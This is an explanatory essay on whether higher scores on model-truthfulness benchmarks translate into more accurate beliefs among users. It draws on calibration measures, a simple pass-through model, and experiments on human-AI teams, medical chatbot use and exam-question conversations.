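# Whether benchmark gains in model truthfulness improve users' belief accuracy

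## What truthfulness benchmarks score and what counts as an accurate belief

A truthfulness benchmark is a fixed test that scores a language model's answers for factual accuracy, calibration, or avoidance of falsehoods. (A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.) Researchers put the questions directly to the model, with no users involved, and compare its answers with a key. Developers use the scores to compare versions of a model, often hoping that a better score will also mean more accurate beliefs among users. Only studies of people can determine whether it does.

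In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model, had correctly answered 67.2% of the questions on a test of factual knowledge. The firm's other figures imply that it answered about 24% wrongly. By December the model's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, answered about 12% wrongly on a revised test from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy, according to the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

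The scores don't show whether an engineer who put her questions to the older model in September and the newer one in December now holds half as many false beliefs, or any fewer at all. She may have already caught most of the older model's errors, or her questions may be nothing like the ones on the test.

### How a factuality benchmark works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent drew the questions from authoritative sources. One question is what the higher heating value of coal coke is, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" counts as incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a table counts as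 not attempted. Another language model grades the replies. The model under test has no search tool or documents, and it is instructed to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and each model is tested on each question once.

The headline score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. It runs from −100 to 100, and a declined question counts as zero. If a model has probability *q* of being right, answering earns it *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points on average, which is positive only when *q* is above one half. On a test that counts only right answers, guessing can never lower the score, and Jackson and colleagues think such tests have probably encouraged confident error.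 The threshold of one half reflects a judgement that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer lost *k* points instead of one, a model should answer only when *q* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). An engineer for whom the harm is nine times the good would want the model to decline when *q* is below 90%.

Scores have risen fast. In November 2025, the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero, the score a program would get for declining every question. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, having answered 79% of the questions correctly.

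Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among those it fails to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, while published scores imply a rate near 57% for Claude Fable 5.2. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model can do well on this measure by declining often, even if it answers few questions correctly.

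"More truthful" can therefore mean two things, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but its hallucination rate was also higher (72.6% against 63.6%). Wrong answers rose from about 22% to about 24% of all questions, so a person who read every answer would have seen more correct answers and more wrong ones from the newer model. Artificial Analysis found the two models level on the headline score.

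The practice of grading refusals separately goes back to SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, wanted a model to answer as many questions correctly as possible and to skip those it was not confident about. An earlier test, TruthfulQA (2021), measured how often models repeat common misconceptions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, list it among the tests that modern models have saturated.

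Two features of SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, limit what we can infer from its scores about users' beliefs. First, the grading instructions ignore hedges when a reply settles on an answer. A reply that names Barack Obama's daughters correctly and adds "but I'm not sure and would have to double check" counts as correct, and a hedged reply that gives a wrong name counts as incorrect, even though the hedge may affect what a reader believes. Second, the benchmark's scores for answers from memory don't reflect how models perform with search. The best model in the paper got 55% of the questions right from memory, but Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results once models could use tools. Someone whose chatbot searches the web may therefore benefit little from improvements in the model's memory.

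### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A model can also attach a confidence to each answer. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, depends on both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

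Suppose three models give the same five answers, three right and two wrong, and differ only in the confidence they state.

| | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | right | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| Answer 2 | right | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| Answer 3 | right | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| Answer 4 | wrong | 60% | 85% | 10% |
| Answer 5 | wrong | 60% | 85% | 10% |
| Average confidence | (60% right) | 60% | 91% | 58% |
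| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Model A scores (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²)/5 = 0.24. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all between right and wrong answers, so a user who sees "60%" five times cannot pick out the two wrong ones. Model B is badly overconfident, but it gives every right answer a higher figure than every wrong one. A user who had learned to distrust an "85%" from this model could sort its answers without a mistake, while a new user would probably accept all five. With Model C, even a new user could tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

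Many papers report a different summary, the expected calibration error. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Model A scores a perfect 0, Model C 0.10 and Model B 0.37, so a ranking by calibration error would put A above C, although C's confidence is the useful one. Five answers are far too few to estimate calibration reliably, but the calculation is the same for five thousand.

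The best broad estimate of how well models are calibrated comes from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one task, models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age, then stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. The researchers looked up the real probability in American life tables. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence on hard questions is a problem for users,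 who presumably turn to a model most often for what they find hard, though what is hard for a person may be easy for a model.

Discrimination on this task varied much more between models than accuracy did. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 among the five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 among the other six.

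All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the nine-point gap may no longer hold for the newest ones. Cruder evidence comes from September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions on a test in which models are told to answer only if confident, and got about 72% of those right. Users ordinarily see phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", but Michael and colleagues had no rule for scoring these, so they left out the 54 cases in which a model gave one instead of the required number.

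A model can also have high average accuracy but answer inconsistently. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When the researchers required success across the variants and repeated runs, the average fell to 85.8%.

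Some of that fall is due to compounding, since a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent tries will be right on all four only 89% of the time. The exam doesn't test factual recall, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, but the same arithmetic applies to factual questions. Two colleagues who ask the same model the same question in slightly different words may get different answers, and a single-try score doesn't measure how often this happens.

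### What counts as an accurate belief

Belief accuracy is how close a person's beliefs are to the truth. Experimenters measure it by counting how many questions a participant answers correctly, by comparing participants' ratings of true claims with their ratings of false ones, or by asking for probabilities and applying the Brier score to them, as they would to a model's. Some researchers also train models on the accuracy of readers' forecasts.

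The choice of measure matters because different measures can give conflicting results. Suppose participants rate true claims at 70 out of 100 and false claims at 40. After talking with a model that stresses how common misinformation is, they rate the true claims at 60 and the false ones at 30. They believe the false claims less, which is what the engineer's case was about, but they also believe the true claims less and distinguish true from false no better than before. In a study that included only false claims, this would look like an improvement.

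Correct answers are also an imperfect measure of accurate belief. A participant who copies a model's correct answer onto an answer sheet scores a point, but she may not believe the answer or remember it a week later. In that case, her score measures reliance, which means adopting or acting on a model's answer. Overreliance is adopting the answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

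Trust is an attitude towards the model, and satisfaction is a judgement about the experience of using it. Developers can easily measure both, but neither is a good stand-in for belief accuracy. Suppose an engineer would get 90% of the questions in her own specialty right unaided, and starts adopting every answer from a model that is right on 79% of them. Her accuracy drops by 11 percentage points, even though she trusts the model completely and may well be delighted with the time she saves. In a field where she would have got 40% right, the same habit would nearly double her accuracy. The benefit depends on the model's accuracy, her own accuracy, and when she adopts its answers.

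### The hope under test

*Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, makes the fullest early case for truthful models. It distinguishes truthfulness, in which a system's statements match the world, from honesty, in which they match what the system believes. It proposes holding AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

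They expected users to benefit in two ways, which could in turn improve public knowledge and democratic decisions. First, people who believe what an AI system states would avoid being deceived. Second, people would have good grounds for trust. This matters because anyone who cannot tell true statements from false ones can reject the falsehoods only by rejecting truths too.

Both benefits are argued for rather than demonstrated. The first holds only for people who believe the statements and understand them as meant. The second requires people to notice that a system has become reliable and to adjust. Evans and colleagues also chose to judge systems by what they state rather than by the effects, because tracing the harm a statement causes is difficult and expensive. That seems sensible as a basis for regulation, but a system could fully meet the standard without anyone having checked whether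 its users were better informed.

*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a direct test of users' belief accuracy. Its list of things that independent evaluators might publish includes experiments on whether people get better or worse at answering questions about a topic after talking with an AI about related ones. If they got systematically worse, that would suggest the AI was misleading them.

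Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) contains a more developed proposal, which again scores the model. Its "epistemic virtue evals" would be an open set of benchmarks, with public rankings, for calibration, bias towards the model's own maker, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They would also penalise hedging that obscures an answer's claims. One component, for a "pedantic mode", would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model and check each against sources. This would cover much of what SimpleQA-style grading leaves out, although the careful reader is still hypothetical.

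Forethought gives three ways the evals should help. Developers can train for what they can measure, public scores would correct the incentive to build products that merely hold attention, and people could consult the rankings when choosing a system. Forethought concedes that most people will never look up the rankings, and aims them at journalists and other opinion leaders. All three mechanisms end with people using better systems, and Forethought assumes that those people will then have more accurate beliefs.

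That further step has several parts, which the coke question can illustrate. The benchmark question specifies the fuel, the unit and the number of decimals. The engineer types a shorter question, and the model may answer about petroleum coke, a different fuel. If it answers "roughly 25", she has to judge how precise that is. She may keep an older figure she remembers, or replace a correct figure with a wrong one, depending partly on how often she has found the model wrong before. Then she passes the number on. If her colleagues all asked the same model, they may all have the same wrong number and take their agreement as confirmation, whereas errors from different handbooks would tend to cancel out when they compared notes.

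## How a gain in model accuracy becomes a gain in user accuracy

Two numbers are enough to track what happens between a model's answer and the engineer's final one. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly when it gets the full question. Let *c* be the chance that a user ends up right on a question the model gets right, and *r* the chance that she ends up right on one it gets wrong. Her accuracy with the model, *U*, is then

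*U* = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

The equation makes no assumptions about how people think, which affects only the values of *c* and *r*. A user can miss a right answer by asking a muddled question, misreading the reply or overruling it, any of which lowers *c* below 1. She can avoid believing a wrong answer if she already knows better, looks the matter up or notices that the reply makes no sense, and these raise *r* above zero.

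Suppose the model improves while *c* and *r* stay the same. On each question the model newly gets right, the user's chance of being right goes from *r* to *c*, so each point the model gains raises her accuracy by *c* − *r* points. This difference is the pass-through, which is 0.55 when *c* = 0.85 and *r* = 0.30. With these values, if the model's benchmark accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, hers rises from 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.74 to 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.7675, a gain of 2.75 points.

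High pass-through is not good in itself. Someone who copies every answer has *c* = 1 and *r* = 0, so her pass-through is perfect, but she makes every mistake the model makes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that a more accurate system can raise performance merely because users comply with it. A user who learns to catch errors raises *r*, which lowers her pass-through but makes her more accurate.

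The weak assumption here is that *c* and *r* stay constant. If the better model also leads users to stop checking, and *r* falls from 0.30 to 0.05, then *U* = 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.73, one percentage point lower than before the improvement. With *c* unchanged, users end up less accurate than before if *r* falls below about 0.12. Whether people do stop checking has to be tested in experiments on how they learn how accurate a model has been.

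The example is somewhat skewed toward a loss because it holds *c* fixed. People who stop checking usually also stop overruling right answers, and a rise in *c* from 0.85 to just over 0.86 would bring *U* back to 0.74. The loss is real only if most of the cases where the model was right but the user ended up wrong had some other cause, such as a misread reply.

*U* also depends on which of the model's answers users adopt, not only on how often they adopt them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case where an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. They score 100% if they override only its wrong answers and 33% if they override only its right ones.

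To see which of these is happening, researchers ask for the person's own answer before showing her the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases where the person and the AI disagree, and one of them is right, into four outcomes: the person rightly keeps her answer, wrongly keeps it, rightly switches to the AI's, or wrongly switches. When the two agree from the start, researchers can't tell whether she relied on the AI. They can calculate *c* and *r* from just the final answers and an answer key, but those values don't show why a user gave the answer she did.

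### How many answers it takes to see the gain

A developer can easily detect a five-point improvement on a benchmark, since on 3,000 questions the gap between 80% and 85% is about five times its standard error. The resulting 2.75-point gain in user accuracy is much harder to detect.

Take an experiment in which one group uses the old model and another uses the new one. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of answers each group must supply:

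*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.74 × 0.26 + 0.7675 × 0.2325] / 0.0275² ≈ 3,850

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. The required sample is about 4,000 independent answers per group.

Answers from one person are not independent, since some people are better at the task than others. If each participant answers 20 questions and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to around 11,000 per group, or 560 people. A study can use fewer people if each person uses both models.

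With 500 independent answers per group, an experiment would detect the gain about one time in six. A difference would be statistically significant only if it were at least 5.3 points, nearly twice the true gain. So a null result from a small study is weak evidence that users gained nothing, and a significant result probably overstates the gain.

### *c* and *r* in an experiment with fixed advice

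The cleanest estimates of the two numbers come from a setting simpler than a chatbot. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed data released with a 2021 experiment led by Gagan Bansal. The data contain 65,840 answers from 1,621 people. Each participant either classified 50 reviews, of books or of beers, as positive or negative, or answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. 283 participants worked alone. The other 1,338 saw an AI's answer and its confidence before giving their own, and in some conditions they also saw an explanation.

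The AI was a classifier trained for the one task, and participants could not ask it questions. They all saw the same advice, so the researchers knew which items it had got wrong.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone (*a*) | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| People with the AI (*U*) | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Effect of advice where the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
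| Effect of advice where the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |
| *c* | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| *r* | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The last two rows follow from the published figures. Riedl and Weidmann calculate how an ideal team would score if it used the AI's answer whenever that was right and an unaided person's answer otherwise. On book reviews, this team scores 96.9%. The AI was right on 84% of the items, so unaided people must have supplied the other 12.9 points by correctly answering about 81% of the items the AI got wrong. Advice lowered their accuracy on those items by 10.9 points, so *r* is about 0.70.

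On all three tasks, people with the AI did better on average than either the AI or people working alone. But on every one of the 23 items the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who had none. The real teams achieved only 38%, 36% and 21% of the improvement that an ideal team could have made over the better of the two working alone.

Pass-through on these tasks is roughly a quarter, a fifth and two fifths. If the AI had been five points more accurate and people had behaved the same way, their own accuracy would have risen by about 1.3, 0.9 and 1.9 points. Confirming the beer-review gain would require about 17,000 independent answers per group. The low values mostly reflect well on the participants, who could read a review for themselves and often overruled the AI's label when it was wrong.

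These figures are also based on averages over particular items, and a better model would not correct a random sample of the current model's errors. On beer reviews, people working without the AI were slightly more accurate on the items it got wrong (86%) than on those it got right (81%), so many of its errors were on items that people found easy. Correcting those errors improves user accuracy less than correcting errors that users would not have caught.

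Twenty LSAT questions are also a small sample. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the items as a sample from a larger pool, the advantage over the better of the two held up on both review tasks. On the LSAT, the advantage was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−2.1 to 9.9). In the same analysis, the losses on items where the AI was wrong held up on all three tasks.

People also differed a good deal in how far they deferred to the AI, so a test with one model may not show who would gain more from a better one. For example, two users could both score 85% with a model that is right 80% of the time, even though one defers more (*c* = 0.95, *r* = 0.45) and the other checks more (*c* = 0.90, *r* = 0.65). With a model that is right 95% of the time, the first would score 92.5% and the second about 89%. With a model that is right less than 80% of the time, the second would score higher.

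### Updates that err in new places

A user who has worked with a model for a while knows something about where it fails, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

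To test the idea, they hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labels objects as defective or not. The worker can accept Marvin's label, earning 4 cents if it is right and losing 16 if it is wrong, or press "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Marvin starts out right 80% of the time, so accepting every label earns nothing on average. Its errors follow a rule, for example that it mislabels blue squares. The worker sees the result of each round and can make money only by working out the rule.

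Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, for example only small blue squares, and their earnings improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Those workers did worse than they would have with the less accurate version, because they had to relearn which objects it got wrong.

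The payoffs let us calculate how much damage an update could do. A worker who has learned the first rule accepts 80% of the labels, all of them right, and earns 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the update moves every error outside the blue squares, but she keeps pressing "compute" on the blue squares and accepting all other labels. She now accepts right labels for 65% of all objects and wrong labels for 15%, so she earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. In the formula, *r* has fallen from 1 to 0 while *a* has gone up.

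Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update avoids this with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Performance improved in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. When they added a penalty for new errors to the training objective, they could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point further increases reduced accuracy sharply.

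Ordinary benchmark scores don't show how many of a model's errors are new. If an update raises the score from 80% to 85%, the updated model may make no new errors, or all of its errors may be new. A developer could compute the compatibility score by running both versions on the same benchmark, without involving users, and could easily publish it next to the headline score.

Language models do change between versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, compared five pairs of versions and found that all five changed in how harshly they graded. Agreement with human graders rose in two pairs, fell in two, and showed no clear change in the fifth. The audit did not include users, so it shows only that the conditions for the problem exist. Marvin's workers also saw the outcome of every decision and could learn Marvin's weaknesses in minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot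 about coke may never find out that the answer was wrong, so she will have less knowledge of the chatbot's weaknesses to lose when it changes, and will take longer to notice that this knowledge is out of date.

### Counting shared evidence twice

A better model can also hurt by repeating evidence the user already has. Suppose the engineer's textbook favours "yes" by odds of 3 to 1, and her own measurements favour "no" by 5 to 1. Together they favour "no" by 5 to 3. She then asks a model whose only evidence is the same textbook, and it favours "yes" by 3 to 1. If she treats this as new evidence and multiplies it in, she counts the textbook twice and arrives at "yes" by 9 to 5.

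Economists call this correlation neglect. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) worked out when this neglect makes advice harmful. In their model, a person and an AI each hold a set of clues about a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Trust, β, is the weight she gives the AI's log-odds when she adds them to her own (β = 1 is full weight). A party with capability τ is right on its own with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

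For a person who ignores the overlap completely, they prove that there are up to three regions, divided by two thresholds for the AI's capability relative to hers:

lower threshold = (β + 2λ − 2) / β

upper threshold = [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ)

Below the lower threshold, the user does best alone (impairment). Between the two thresholds, she does best with the AI (complementarity). Above the upper threshold, the AI does best without her (automation). The impairment region exists only if the overlap λ is greater than 1 − β/2, so at full trust (β = 1) the overlap must exceed one half. As the overlap grows, the thresholds move closer together, and at λ = 1 they meet where the user and the AI are equally capable.

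Suppose a person is right 76% of the time unaided and gives the AI full weight. At 90% overlap, advice hurts her if the AI is less than about 74% accurate and helps her if it is between 74% and 77% accurate. Above 77%, she would do better to copy it. At 50% overlap, advice never hurts her, and she is more accurate than the AI until its accuracy reaches about 82%.

Within the impairment region, improving the AI can lower her accuracy. At 90% overlap, her accuracy falls from 75.7% to 75.1% when the AI's rises from 56% to 65%. This small loss is close to the largest possible at this overlap and trust. The equations imply that the decline always stops before the AI reaches half the person's capability, whatever the trust and overlap, so someone who consults a model stronger than herself is safe from this harm. Specialists are more exposed to it. An expert who is right 95% of the time alone, and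 who fully trusts a model whose clues she already has, keeps losing accuracy as the model improves until it is about 83% accurate, but her accuracy falls only to about 94%.

There is little evidence that people behave this way with chatbots. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from crowdworkers using two chat models. The overlap was only 0.07 to 0.13, and the data ruled out complete neglect. The workers gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have.

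A more suggestive case is a trivia tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), where teams of experienced players answered, saw suggestions from two AI agents, and answered again. The teams did better with the AIs than either humans or AIs did alone. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice and were wrongly swayed 1.7% of the time. But when one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Teams would also behave this way if they took the agreement as independent support, when the same clue had perhaps misled both them and the agent.

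### Better than the person, or better than the best of the two

Most experiments on AI advice compare people who have it with people who don't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, nearly all from before chatbots were in wide use. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

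A person deciding whether to consult a model cares about the first comparison. The second shows whether her judgement adds anything to the model's. *U* exceeds *a* only if (1 − *a*)·*r* is greater than *a*·(1 − *c*), meaning that she corrects more errors than she introduces. This requires the model's accuracy to be below *r* / (*r* + 1 − *c*). For the user with *c* = 0.85 and *r* = 0.30 the limit is two thirds, so if the model is right 80% of the time, she would be more accurate if she simply copied its answers. For the people in the fixed-advice experiment, the limits are about 94% on book reviews, 90% on beer reviews and 72% on the LSAT.

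As models improve, then, users who don't change how they respond to a model's answers will become less accurate than the model, because they will have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly reject. The pooled results fit this. When people were stronger than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, but better than people alone by 0.74.

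Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI, and they illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 55% and the two together 69%, so people must have replaced at least 5% of the AI's right answers with wrong ones. When classifying birds, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81% and the two together 90%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's wrong answers.

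The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and code the studies. Their October run covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 effects that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than the 0.23 reported in 2024, but the margins of error overlap and the two analyses share almost no studies.

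The estimate of 0.53 may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which could happen if small studies are published mainly when they find an effect. The outcomes also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, and people checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

Experimental design may explain part of the shortfall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most gave participants no feedback on whether they had been right. Those that did showed somewhat better combined results, though this finding is tentative. Without feedback, people have little chance to raise *r*.

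Both syntheses compare AI with no AI, so neither measures pass-through, which requires comparing a better model with a worse one among similar users. The 2026 analysis found larger gains where the AI was stronger than the person, but that comparison is across different tasks and people. Fewer experiments vary the model directly. In one where people could question chat models, Riedl and Weidmann report that a 32-point gap between two models shrank to about six points among their users, which suggests that pass-through is low.

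## What is lost when a person has to ask the question

In the experiment with fixed advice, participants saw the AI's answer to the complete item without having to ask for it. A chatbot user has to describe her problem first, and the model can only answer what she typed, as with the engineer's shortened question about coke. Two studies measured this effect by giving the same problems to models alone and to people who could talk with those models. People using the models did no better in one study than others who mostly used a search engine, but did much better in the other than people with no help.

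### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in autumn 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios. One describes a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache on an evening out at the cinema. Others involve gallstones, pneumonia or a common cold. The scenarios mix symptoms with details of the patient's life and medical history, some of them irrelevant, so participants had to work out what mattered.

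They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list, even if it also included wrong guesses.

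Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also put the full scenarios and questions directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
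| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users named one a third of the time, the control group did so about 47% of the time. The groups did not detectably differ in judging the level of care needed. About 43% of these answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

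Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 94.9% of cases when the models answered alone, about 69% in conversation, and under 34.5% in users' answers. In the formula for user accuracy, *c* is therefore below 0.4.

To see what went wrong in the conversations, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, and nine never did. One person with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Nine in 30 is 30%, close to the 26-point drop between the models alone and the models in conversation, but the sample is too small to put much weight on the similarity.

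Two participants with the headache scenario wrote very similar messages to GPT-4o, describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues treat the difference in advice as a sign that models respond inconsistently to similar messages, but it may have been reasonable given what each participant had typed. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began.

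The models also made errors. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In another, the model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Relevant conditions were also lost after the model had answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than random picks from the model's suggestions. Shortening the list that much at random would discard 40% of the relevant conditions on average.

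The scoring probably exaggerates the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5%, because a longer list has a better chance of containing a match. There was still a loss on the level of care, where everyone gave exactly one answer, but it was much smaller. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, about 13 percentage points more than their users.

Participants didn't seem to notice this loss. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to family and friends for medical purposes, although they had done no better at judging the level of care needed and worse at naming conditions.

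### Exam questions turned into conversations

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, ran a similar comparison using 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on which developers have long reported scores. In the main experiment, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. In the "answer-first" condition, workers tried each of the nine questions themselves before they could chat. In the "direct-to-AI" condition, they could chat immediately. Workers earned ten cents for each right answer.

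The researchers scored the models alone in two ways. Many leaderboards use a letter-only format, in which the model must reply with just A, B, C or D. These scores differed from the accuracy of the model's users by 21 percentage points on average. In a free-text format, the model received the same question and options but could reply however it liked, and a second model extracted its answer. These scores differed from user accuracy by 10 points. The free-text scores were probably closer because the model could work through a problem as it would in a conversation, which the letter-only format prevents.

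The two models scored 25 points apart on the free-text test. Their users scored 9 points apart when they went directly to the AI and 5 points apart when they answered on their own first, so pass-through was 0.36 and 0.20 respectively. It was presumably lower when people answered first because they already had an answer to fall back on.

The free-text scores also poorly predicted which questions users would get right. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was 0.45 in one condition and 0.46 in the other. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been 0.88 to 0.94 if users had been as accurate as the model on each question, so small samples can't explain the low correlations. The scores predicted how much users would improve on a question even less well, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27.

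Most conversations looked nothing like the benchmark. In only 34% did the user type a near-exact version of the question, receive an answer and submit it. The researchers looked closely at questions that GPT-4o got right in all 50 attempts on its own. Users still ended up with a wrong answer in more than 300 conversations about them. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of those conversations, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. (Another instance of GPT-4o did this sorting, so the percentages are approximate.)

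Often the user had asked a related question that left out part of the problem. For example, one benchmark question is which of four numbers could *not* have been rounded to 500. Someone who asks only how rounding to the nearest hundred works will get a correct explanation and may still choose the wrong number.

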